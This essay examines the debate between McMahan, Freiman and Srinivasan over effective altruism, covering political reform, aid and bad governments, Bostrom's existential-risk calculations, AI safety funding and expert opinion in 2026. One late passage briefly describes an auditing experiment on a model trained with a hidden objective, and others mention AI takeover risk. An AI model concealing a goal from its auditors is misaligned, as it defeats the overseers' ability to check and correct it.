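Freiman defends direct aid with a larger version of Singer's pond. Hundreds of children are drowning in a lake, and the community is building a fence around it. You can save several children as a lifeguard, or you can help build the fence, which will have either plenty of builders without you or too few even with you. Freiman concludes that you should spend all your volunteer hours as a lifeguard. He thinks political activity is usually like work on the fence, so he rejects even the moderate advice to put some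 charitable effort into politics. On his view, a surgeon who could save a life in the time it takes to choose a candidate and vote should stay in the operating theatre. Freiman admits that nobody would build the fence if everyone reasoned this way, but he replies that everyone would also starve if all farmers became neurosurgeons, and that this is no objection to neurosurgery.

He limits the argument to the duty to help others and sets aside duties such as avoiding complicity in unjust institutions. This leaves out part of Srinivasan's concern, because she thinks it is wrong to profit from exploited labour however much good the profits do.

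The verdict about the lake is correct because Freiman stipulates that your help with the fence makes no difference. Outside the example, you would rarely know this. Suppose the finished fence would save 300 children, and you would save three as a lifeguard. If there is one chance in 1,000 that your work decides whether the fence gets finished, building saves 0.3 children in expectation, so you should be a lifeguard. At one in 100, the two choices tie. At one in 50, building saves six in expectation, so it is the better choice even though your work will almost certainly change nothing.

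Freiman himself reasons this way in his reply to Dietz. He says that as pledges to the lobbying campaign approach the target, donors should join, because a rising chance of saving thousands of lives is worth more than saving one. He also notes that several writers, including MacAskill, think a vote in a swing state can be very valuable, though Freiman has argued against them elsewhere. So he can't assume that political contributions are inconsequential, and someone has to estimate the chance and the benefit in each case.

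He is probably right about anti-capitalist revolution, since one more revolutionary has almost no chance of deciding the outcome and the benefits are disputed. Narrower reforms are harder to dismiss. Theodore Lechterman's *The Effective Altruist's Political Problem* (2020) cites an estimate by the philosopher Thomas Pogge that alterable features of global institutions deprive the poor of nearly $1 trillion a year. Private donations from rich countries to developing ones came to $64 billion in 2014. If Pogge is roughly right, a campaign with a 1 in 100 chance of recovering a thousandth of the loss would have an expected value of about $10 million a year.

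Freiman also puts the burden of proof on the radicals. GiveWell's donors have given $2 billion, which he says will save over 200,000 lives, and he wants evidence that anti-capitalist politics would have done more with the money. That is a fair demand on anyone who claims to know that it would have, but Srinivasan doesn't claim this. Alice Crary (2024) argues that it is effective altruists who lack the resources to judge justice movements "ineffective". Since neither side has a good figure for what such politics would achieve, a donor can reasonably choose the benefit she can estimate, but she can't be confident that this does the most good.

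### Aid that makes life easier for bad governments

McMahan says that no philosopher changed his mind about effective altruism, but he finds some criticisms from development economists "quite forceful". He cites Emily Clough and Angus Deaton, who he says show that charities can get in the way of governments that might do the job better. He says they also show that aid can keep popular discontent low enough for a dictator to survive it, and can pay for services the dictator would otherwise have to provide, leaving him more money for soldiers and weapons. Deaton also argues that a government that needs taxes needs some cooperation from taxpayers, which gives them influence over it, and that large flows of aid weaken that influence. Oxfam's *Why Angus Deaton is (mostly) wrong to attack aid for undermining politics* quotes this argument to dispute it.

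This concession damages McMahan's analogy with the doctor, but he doesn't return to it. Suppose a free field hospital allows a warlord to spend his medical budget on ammunition. The doctor may still be right to treat the wounded, but he can no longer leave the causes of the war to somebody else, because his own work is now one of those causes. McMahan's division of labour works only if the people giving relief don't obstruct the people seeking reform.

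The concession brings McMahan fairly close to Srinivasan. She and Deaton both think poverty persists because of how power is organised, and they want some of the same changes. In an interview excerpted in *Julia Galef and Angus Deaton podcast discussion of RCT*, Deaton says he favours help *for* Africa, such as fairer trade policy and less punitive drug patents, over help *in* Africa. He credits the phrase to the economist Jagdish Bhagwati, and agrees that effective altruists could do more good through politics. But Deaton also thinks aid can do harm, which Srinivasan never says about the charities in MacAskill's book.

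An effective altruist can accept Deaton's point without giving up any principle by counting damage to institutions as a harm, but this damage is hard to quantify. Lechterman found that in 2016 GiveWell had considered whether gifts to the Against Malaria Foundation displace government spending on health, and had written, "We have little sense of how important a concern this is". Srinivasan's objection about calculation, which McMahan passed over, therefore applies to the one criticism he thought effective altruists must not ignore.

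The philosopher Larry Temkin, who agrees with the movement that the rich must help the poor, developed Deaton's worries in his book *Being Good in a World of Need*. *Being Good in a World of Uncertainty*, a sympathetic reply to Temkin's earlier work, describes the conflict he sees. Each donor has most reason to fund the agency with the best record, while donors together have most reason to reduce poverty in the long run. As in Dietz's game, direct gifts fail to advance the joint project, but here they may also damage it. The reply attributes the problem to a narrow idea of effectiveness. A diet of sugar looks effective if one measures only energy over the next hour, and an agency can look effective if nobody checks what it does to public institutions. The reply suggests that effective altruists pool their efforts for a few years on one feasible reform of the global order, such as changing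 trade rules, drug patents or the laws that let dictators sell their countries' natural resources.

The evidence that aid props up bad governments is weaker than McMahan implies. Temkin relied heavily on Deaton, and acknowledged that he had offered no empirical evidence for his own concerns. Brookings' *Angus Deaton, his Nobel Prize, and foreign aid* lists several studies with contrary findings. Thad Dunning found that aid had a positive effect on democracy in Africa after the Cold War. Sarah Bermeo found that after 1992 aid from democratic donors was associated with a higher likelihood of democratic transition, while aid from non-democratic donors was not. These studies concern foreign aid and national politics, so they provide little evidence about whether free nets discourage a health ministry from buying its own. Deaton's argument about tax concerns *large* flows of aid, and a net charity's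 budget is small by comparison. The commentary *Effective altruism's blind spot* discusses cash transfers and bed nets directly, and argues that effective altruists systematically underestimate their unintended harms.

### Effective altruists in politics

Some effective altruists were doing political work before McMahan wrote, as Srinivasan acknowledged. Berkey mentions that the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder GiveWell helped to create, worked on several areas of US policy. Effective altruists later spent large sums on politics. In 2022 a political action committee set up by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried spent $11 million supporting Carrick Flynn, a candidate for Congress in Oregon. Flynn had worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and had voted in two of the previous 30 elections, according to MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism, where the far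 future counts a lot more* (2022).

Novara Media's *Effective Altruism Is Infiltrating UK Politics and It’s Time We Woke Up* (2023) reported on the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank that works on extreme risks, including those from AI. Two former civil servants founded the think tank, which had received over £2 million a year, much of it from the Skype developer Jaan Tallinn and the writer Sam Harris. The Centre for Effective Altruism funded a civil servant on a career break to run a mentoring service for people entering government. A source in the Cabinet Office described a "revolving door" between such groups and the civil service.

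Critics can hardly say now that effective altruists ignore institutions, and some have changed their complaint. MIT Technology Review called the movement a conservative project that concentrates decisions among a few technocrats. This is close to Srinivasan's remark that the movement studies power only to align itself with it. Yet reformers of every kind try to influence officials, so trying to do so can't be what is wrong with effective altruism. The left-wing think tank IPPR, for instance, raised £2.7 million in 2021, according to Novara Media.

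Lechterman makes a better objection, that when rich people move their money from aid into advocacy, they may drown out people who have less. The $11 million spent on one seat in Congress is an obvious example. He also expects the movement's fondness for measurement to lead it towards superficial policy changes and away from the deeper ones its critics want. He therefore warns those critics that they may not like the results if the movement turns to politics.

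Freiman's own advice bears him out. Freiman recommends political causes that are large, neglected and tractable, and his main example is US spending on pandemic prevention. Covid-19 cost the country an estimated $16 trillion, and preparations for the next pandemic remain underfunded. He expects little opposition, because voters notice when their prescriptions get more expensive but won't notice a small shift within a federal budget of over $6 trillion. More money for pandemic prevention may be excellent policy, but a strategy that relies on voters' inattention is far from the alternative vision of society that Srinivasan wanted philosophers to propose.

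## The review's passage on AI risk, which McMahan left unanswered

Many effective altruists care about pandemics partly because a bad enough one could end the human race. They call this an existential risk, a term that also covers a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. But according to Srinivasan, the existential risk they most "like to worry about" is an AI that takes over the world and destroys humanity.

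The passage on AI risk gave Srinivasan's review its title, though it fills only two paragraphs. In it she complains about minute probabilities and about how the conclusion flatters Silicon Valley. She also says that effective altruists' favoured remedy is more money for "AI research".

### Where the complaints came from

Srinivasan relied on Dylan Matthews, then a journalist at Vox, who had attended the Effective Altruism Global conference at Google's campus in California that summer. NextBillion's *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015) reprinted the opening of his report. When Matthews questioned the attention to AI, people told him that even a "very, very, very small likelihood" of reducing the risk mattered more than global poverty, because 10⁵² people (a 1 followed by 52 zeros) might live in the future. Ball (2021), in *My expected value is bigger than yours*,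 quotes Matthews's answer that this logic could defend almost anything, including paying a wizard who promises to prevent extinction with a spell. Philosophers call this puzzle Pascal's mugging. If a promise is big enough, even a tiny chance that it is true seems to outweigh every ordinary use of your money.

Matthews also made the complaint about flattery. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Has Effective Altruism Lost Its Focus on Real Problems?* (2015) quotes his view that the movement's ideas increasingly reflected its members' "class position and interests". He also struggled to think of any way to tackle AI risk except more AI research, which might bring the catastrophe closer. Srinivasan repeated the point about research but left out the more interesting worry that it could backfire.

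### Bostrom's sum

The figure of 10⁵² lives comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), supposes that humanity spreads through space and that most future minds run on computers. He then gives this estimate only a 1 per cent chance of being correct, and considers cutting existential risk by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point, which is 10⁻²⁰. The expected number of lives saved is

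10⁵² × 0.01 × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰.

Srinivasan's review gives a different total, a hundred billion times the value of saving a billion people, which is 10¹¹ × 10⁹ = 10²⁰ lives. Participants in the forum thread *Help me understand this expected value calculation* worked out that the error was Bostrom's. His published total is too small by a factor of ten billion, and Srinivasan repeated it. Matthews changed it, writing that the cut would save 100 billion *more* lives than preventing the genocide of a billion people.

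The mistake doesn't make bed nets the better choice, since 10²⁰ lives would outweigh their benefits too. But it supports Srinivasan's suspicion, because if a total can be wrong by a factor of ten billion without changing anyone's conclusion, that conclusion depends almost entirely on the assumptions.

Bostrom states some of those assumptions openly. He assumes that the value of lives adds up, and that a life counts the same whenever it occurs and whether or not the person already exists. He also gives a more modest estimate, and its arithmetic is right. If a billion people can live on Earth for a billion years, there could be 10¹⁶ more lives of normal length, so cutting the risk by a millionth of a percentage point would save 100 million of them.

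Thorstad argues in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that estimates like these are inflated. One way to inflate them is to assume that surviving the present danger secures the whole future. If every century instead carried a 20 per cent chance of extinction, people who got through this one could expect about four more, or 40 billion lives at roughly ten billion a century. This is five times the number of people now alive, but far fewer than 10⁵².

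Bostrom reported that people who had studied existential risk typically put the total for this century at 10 to 20 per cent, though he admitted that such estimates rest heavily on subjective judgement. He chose a billionth of a billionth to show how small a reduction in that risk would be enough on his assumptions, not because he thought the danger itself was tiny. Srinivasan's passage makes it easy to confuse the chance of a catastrophe with the chance that a donation prevents it.

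### Counting only people now alive

Srinivasan objects to ranking hypothetical catastrophes above "actual living people". But living people would also die in such a catastrophe, so a donor can weigh the risk without counting future generations. With 8 billion people alive, cutting the risk of extinction by 0.001 percentage points saves 80,000 lives in expectation. At $5,000 a life, a round figure above the $3,400 in MacAskill's book, saving as many people with bed nets would cost $400 million. A donor who could buy that reduction in risk for less would save more lives per dollar, in expectation, than one who bought nets.

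| Cut in extinction risk | Expected lives saved among 8 billion people | Cost of saving as many at $5,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 80 million | $400 billion |
| 0.001 percentage points | 80,000 | $400 million |
| 0.000001 percentage points | 80 | $400,000 |
| Bostrom's billionth of a billionth of a point | less than a ten-billionth of one life | far less than a cent |

Without the 10⁵² future people in the calculation, the size of the reduction in risk matters a great deal. Matthews had written that a $1,000 gift to an AI risk charity might cut the danger by about 10⁻¹⁷ or by something like 10⁻⁶⁶, and that nobody could tell which.

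The blogger Scott Alexander answered Matthews in *Stop Adding Zeroes* (Slate Star Codex, 2015). He imagined an AI researcher who is about to launch a dangerous program when a tornado carries him off. A meteorite then hits him, terrorists blow up the building he lands on, and he turns out to have won the lottery twice in a row, on the day after Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders tie in a presidential election. Alexander put the probability of all this at about 10⁻⁶⁵, ten times Matthews's lower figure for the donation. The comparison is a good reason not to use 10⁻⁶⁶ as an estimate, but it doesn't help anyone choose between the rows of the table.

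Carey (2015), in *A response to Matthews on AI risk*, pointed out that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the charity Matthews had in mind, had rejected the argument from tiny probabilities years earlier. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had invented Pascal's mugging as an unsolved puzzle. Carey also thought that Matthews had given reasons to be unsure about AI, such as whether intelligence alone would let a machine dominate people, and that someone unsure should guess nearer to 50 per cent than to 10⁻¹⁵. This is a fair reply about the danger but much less convincing about the donation, because a person can think a disaster quite likely and still have no idea how to prevent it.

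Carey's comparison with elections is better. He quotes Robert Wiblin's estimate that a volunteer on a US presidential campaign has between one chance in 100,000 and one in 10 million of swinging the result. Few people think these odds make volunteering absurd, and 0.001 percentage points is one in 100,000, the top of that range. But past elections give some basis for estimating a volunteer's chances, and there is no comparable record for human extinction.

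The open question is whether any amount of spending cuts the risk by 0.001 points. Effective altruists were still arguing about it in 2026, in a forum thread headed *The AI people have been right a lot*. One sceptic saw no clear evidence that the safety movement had reduced existential risk, and thought AI companies would have studied the inner workings of their models anyway, because customers don't want a black box. Others credited the movement with better-staffed government safety institutes and outside evaluators, and with training people who now work on the problem.

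They also discussed an experiment in which teams of auditors looked for a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a model. A team that could only send the model queries failed to find it, while teams with access to the model's internal workings and training data had better tools. The sceptic compared this to killing cancer cells in a petri dish. The comparison seems about right, because the experiment is evidence that a method can work, but a donor can't infer from it how far the risk of extinction has fallen. Another participant raised the possibility that early safety advocates had done harm by getting the future leaders of AI companies excited about the technology, and so starting the race sooner. If so, some of the spending may have increased the risk.

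### What the money of 2015 paid for

Srinivasan writes as if AI research and AI safety research were the same thing. Safety research aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, and someone can support it while wanting work on more capable systems to slow down. Carey noted that the AI professor Stuart Russell had recommended shifting effort from building more capable systems to safety research, and that people worried about AI were also lobbying politicians and forecasting the technology's progress.

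The stated purpose of that year's largest new programme was safety. In January 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a Boston non-profit, for research on making AI safe and beneficial. CSER (2015), a Cambridge research centre that Musk advised, announced that most of the money would go to technical work and the rest to fields such as economics, law and ethics. In *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, Kumar (2015) reports that by July the institute had picked 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants to share about $7 million. Some would study how an AI system could learn what people want by watching them. Others would work on getting AI systems to explain their decisions, keeping weapons under human control, or the economic effects of AI. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, complained that talk of the *Terminator*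 films distracted people from the real issues.

So the review is wrong about what the money was for, though it is less certain that all the recipients used it as intended. When Open Philanthropy, which had contributed $1,186,000, looked back at the programme after a year and a half, it had become more concerned that some proposals were about safety only in name and that the researchers were carrying on with what they would have done anyway. It still judged 13 of the projects promising or particularly likely to help the field grow. Many of the three-year projects had budgets of around $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy would have expected a single graduate student to cost.

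### McMahan's silence

McMahan could have made most of these corrections himself. But *Philosophical Critiques of Effective Altruism* defends the movement mainly as a fight against poverty and doesn't mention AI, even though the review it answers is titled "Stop the Robot Apocalypse". He doesn't seem to have written about AI risk elsewhere either.

The omission hides a tension in McMahan's defence. He prefers direct aid to political reform partly because it is more likely to succeed, but work on existential risk is much less likely to succeed than distributing bed nets. He would have to treat AI safety research and campaigns for fairer trade rules alike, whether he counts their long odds against them or lets high stakes make up for those odds.

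In a footnote, Berkey observes that effective altruists who support work on existential risk already accept that a small chance of a very large benefit can be worth more than a near-certain smaller one. He says they should therefore be open to long-shot political reforms too, and thinks that they mostly are. But he suspects that many critics who want those reforms regard work on existential risk as misguided, and he can't see what principle would rank political reform above both bed nets and preventing extinction.

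This is awkward for Srinivasan, who mocks an "extremely remote chance" of preventing a catastrophe but wants effective altruists to take anti-capitalist revolution seriously. She could reply that people have a duty to oppose injustice whatever the odds. That would be a principled difference, but it would also mean that the small probability was never her main objection to AI safety.

### McMahan on extinction

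McMahan has said more about extinction itself. Scripps College (2024) and the University of Illinois' *Colloquium lecture* (2025) announced talks by him titled "Human Extinction and the Morality of Procreation". The philosopher Melinda Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*, quotes his view that extinction would be "the worst of all practically possible events, or outcomes".

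McMahan's argument uses a case invented by Jonathan Glover, in which a pill makes everyone now alive as well off as possible but also infertile. Roberts illustrates it with numbers. If everybody takes the pill, existing people have lives worth 10 each and nobody comes after them. If many refuse it, existing people have lives worth 8 each, and a great many future people have lives worth 10. Everyone who exists in the first outcome is better off there than in the second. So if taking the pill still makes things worse, as McMahan believes, the reason must involve the people who will never be born. He concludes that these merely possible people matter for their own sakes.

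Roberts agrees that possible people matter but denies that this makes extinction bad. On the view she defends, a loss counts against an outcome only if the person who suffers it exists in that outcome. Creating a miserable child is therefore worse than not creating her, because she exists and suffers, but failing to create a happy child is not a loss that counts, because that child never exists. McMahan thinks that if a possible child's misery is a reason against creating her, a possible child's happiness should be a reason in favour.

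Their disagreement matters a great deal to Bostrom's sum. If McMahan is right, the people who would never be born count as part of the loss from extinction, although he needn't add them up as Bostrom does. Roberts's view excludes them. An AI that killed everyone would still inflict a terrible loss on 8 billion people, so the calculation for people now alive holds on either view.

Roberts also sees a drawback to McMahan's position and believes McMahan sees it too. If extinction is the worst thing that could happen, preventing it might justify making life much worse for people who already exist. This is close to Srinivasan's complaint about actual living people, so McMahan's later work gives him reasons both to take AI risk seriously and to answer her.

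### Opinion in 2026

Matthews (2026) now says, in *The AI people have been right a lot*, that it is "extremely, extremely obvious that I was wrong" to dismiss the people he met in 2015. One of them, Chris Olah, more or less founded the study of what happens inside AI models and later co-founded Anthropic. Another, Amanda Askell, shaped the personality of Anthropic's model Claude. Matthews says he had trusted mainstream institutions to notice anything important and had been prejudiced against whatever sounded like futurism.

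He retracts less than his apology might suggest. He now thinks the AI people were right that the technology would improve quickly and matter enormously, but he doesn't say they were right about how dangerous it is, and he doesn't withdraw the wizard example. He also now works for the renamed Open Philanthropy, so he is no longer an outside observer.

Some specialists now estimate the risk from AI to be so high that minute probabilities are irrelevant. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (September 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent, though he judged current models low-risk. Forbes Australia's *"Sock puppets"* (November 2026) quoted Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, on "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". If Hubinger is right, cutting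 the risk of extinction by 0.001 percentage points would remove at most a ten-thousandth of it, which doesn't sound outlandish to attempt.

These are personal judgements, and other informed people expect slower change. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047. The question was about ability, not extinction, but those dates fit poorly with a takeover by 2029. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did. They have also argued that estimates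 of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy, which is a more sober version of Srinivasan's complaint.

Nobody in this dispute is multiplying by 10⁵², and the estimates at issue are far larger than a billionth of a billionth. Srinivasan's mockery therefore holds up poorly today, even if the more worried specialists turn out to be mistaken. Her doubt that anyone can put a trustworthy number on such risks holds up much better.

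### Who gains from the belief

Srinivasan named Musk, Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn as major funders of research on existential risk, then asked, "Who doesn't want to believe that their work is of overwhelming humanitarian significance?" The claim that their industry may kill everyone is unflattering to engineers in one way, though it does imply that they are important. Carey protested that critics dismissed people worried about AI as amateurs if they weren't computer scientists and as self-serving if they were. McMahan complains that the critics' objections are often *ad hominem*, aimed at people instead of arguments. Srinivasan's question would have been a fair example, because a belief can be true even if it is convenient for the people who hold it.

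The financial ties are much stronger now than when Srinivasan wrote. Dario Amodei, who helped select the 2015 grants as an adviser to Open Philanthropy, is now Anthropic's chief executive. A participant in the 2026 forum thread reported that the company's seven founders had pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, then worth roughly $37.8 billion. That was nearly ten times the total that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, had ever disbursed. The participant expected much of the money to go to causes such as global health, so funding for bed nets may also come to depend on an AI company's success.

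However, someone with a stake in Anthropic gains when it builds and sells more powerful models, and would probably lose from a long delay. That gives outsiders more reason to distrust such a person's reassurances than their warnings. In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published an appeal titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Employees who take his advice may give up a large salary and valuable shares, so self-interest doesn't explain well why they think AI is dangerous. It could be partly why others who share their fears have stayed.
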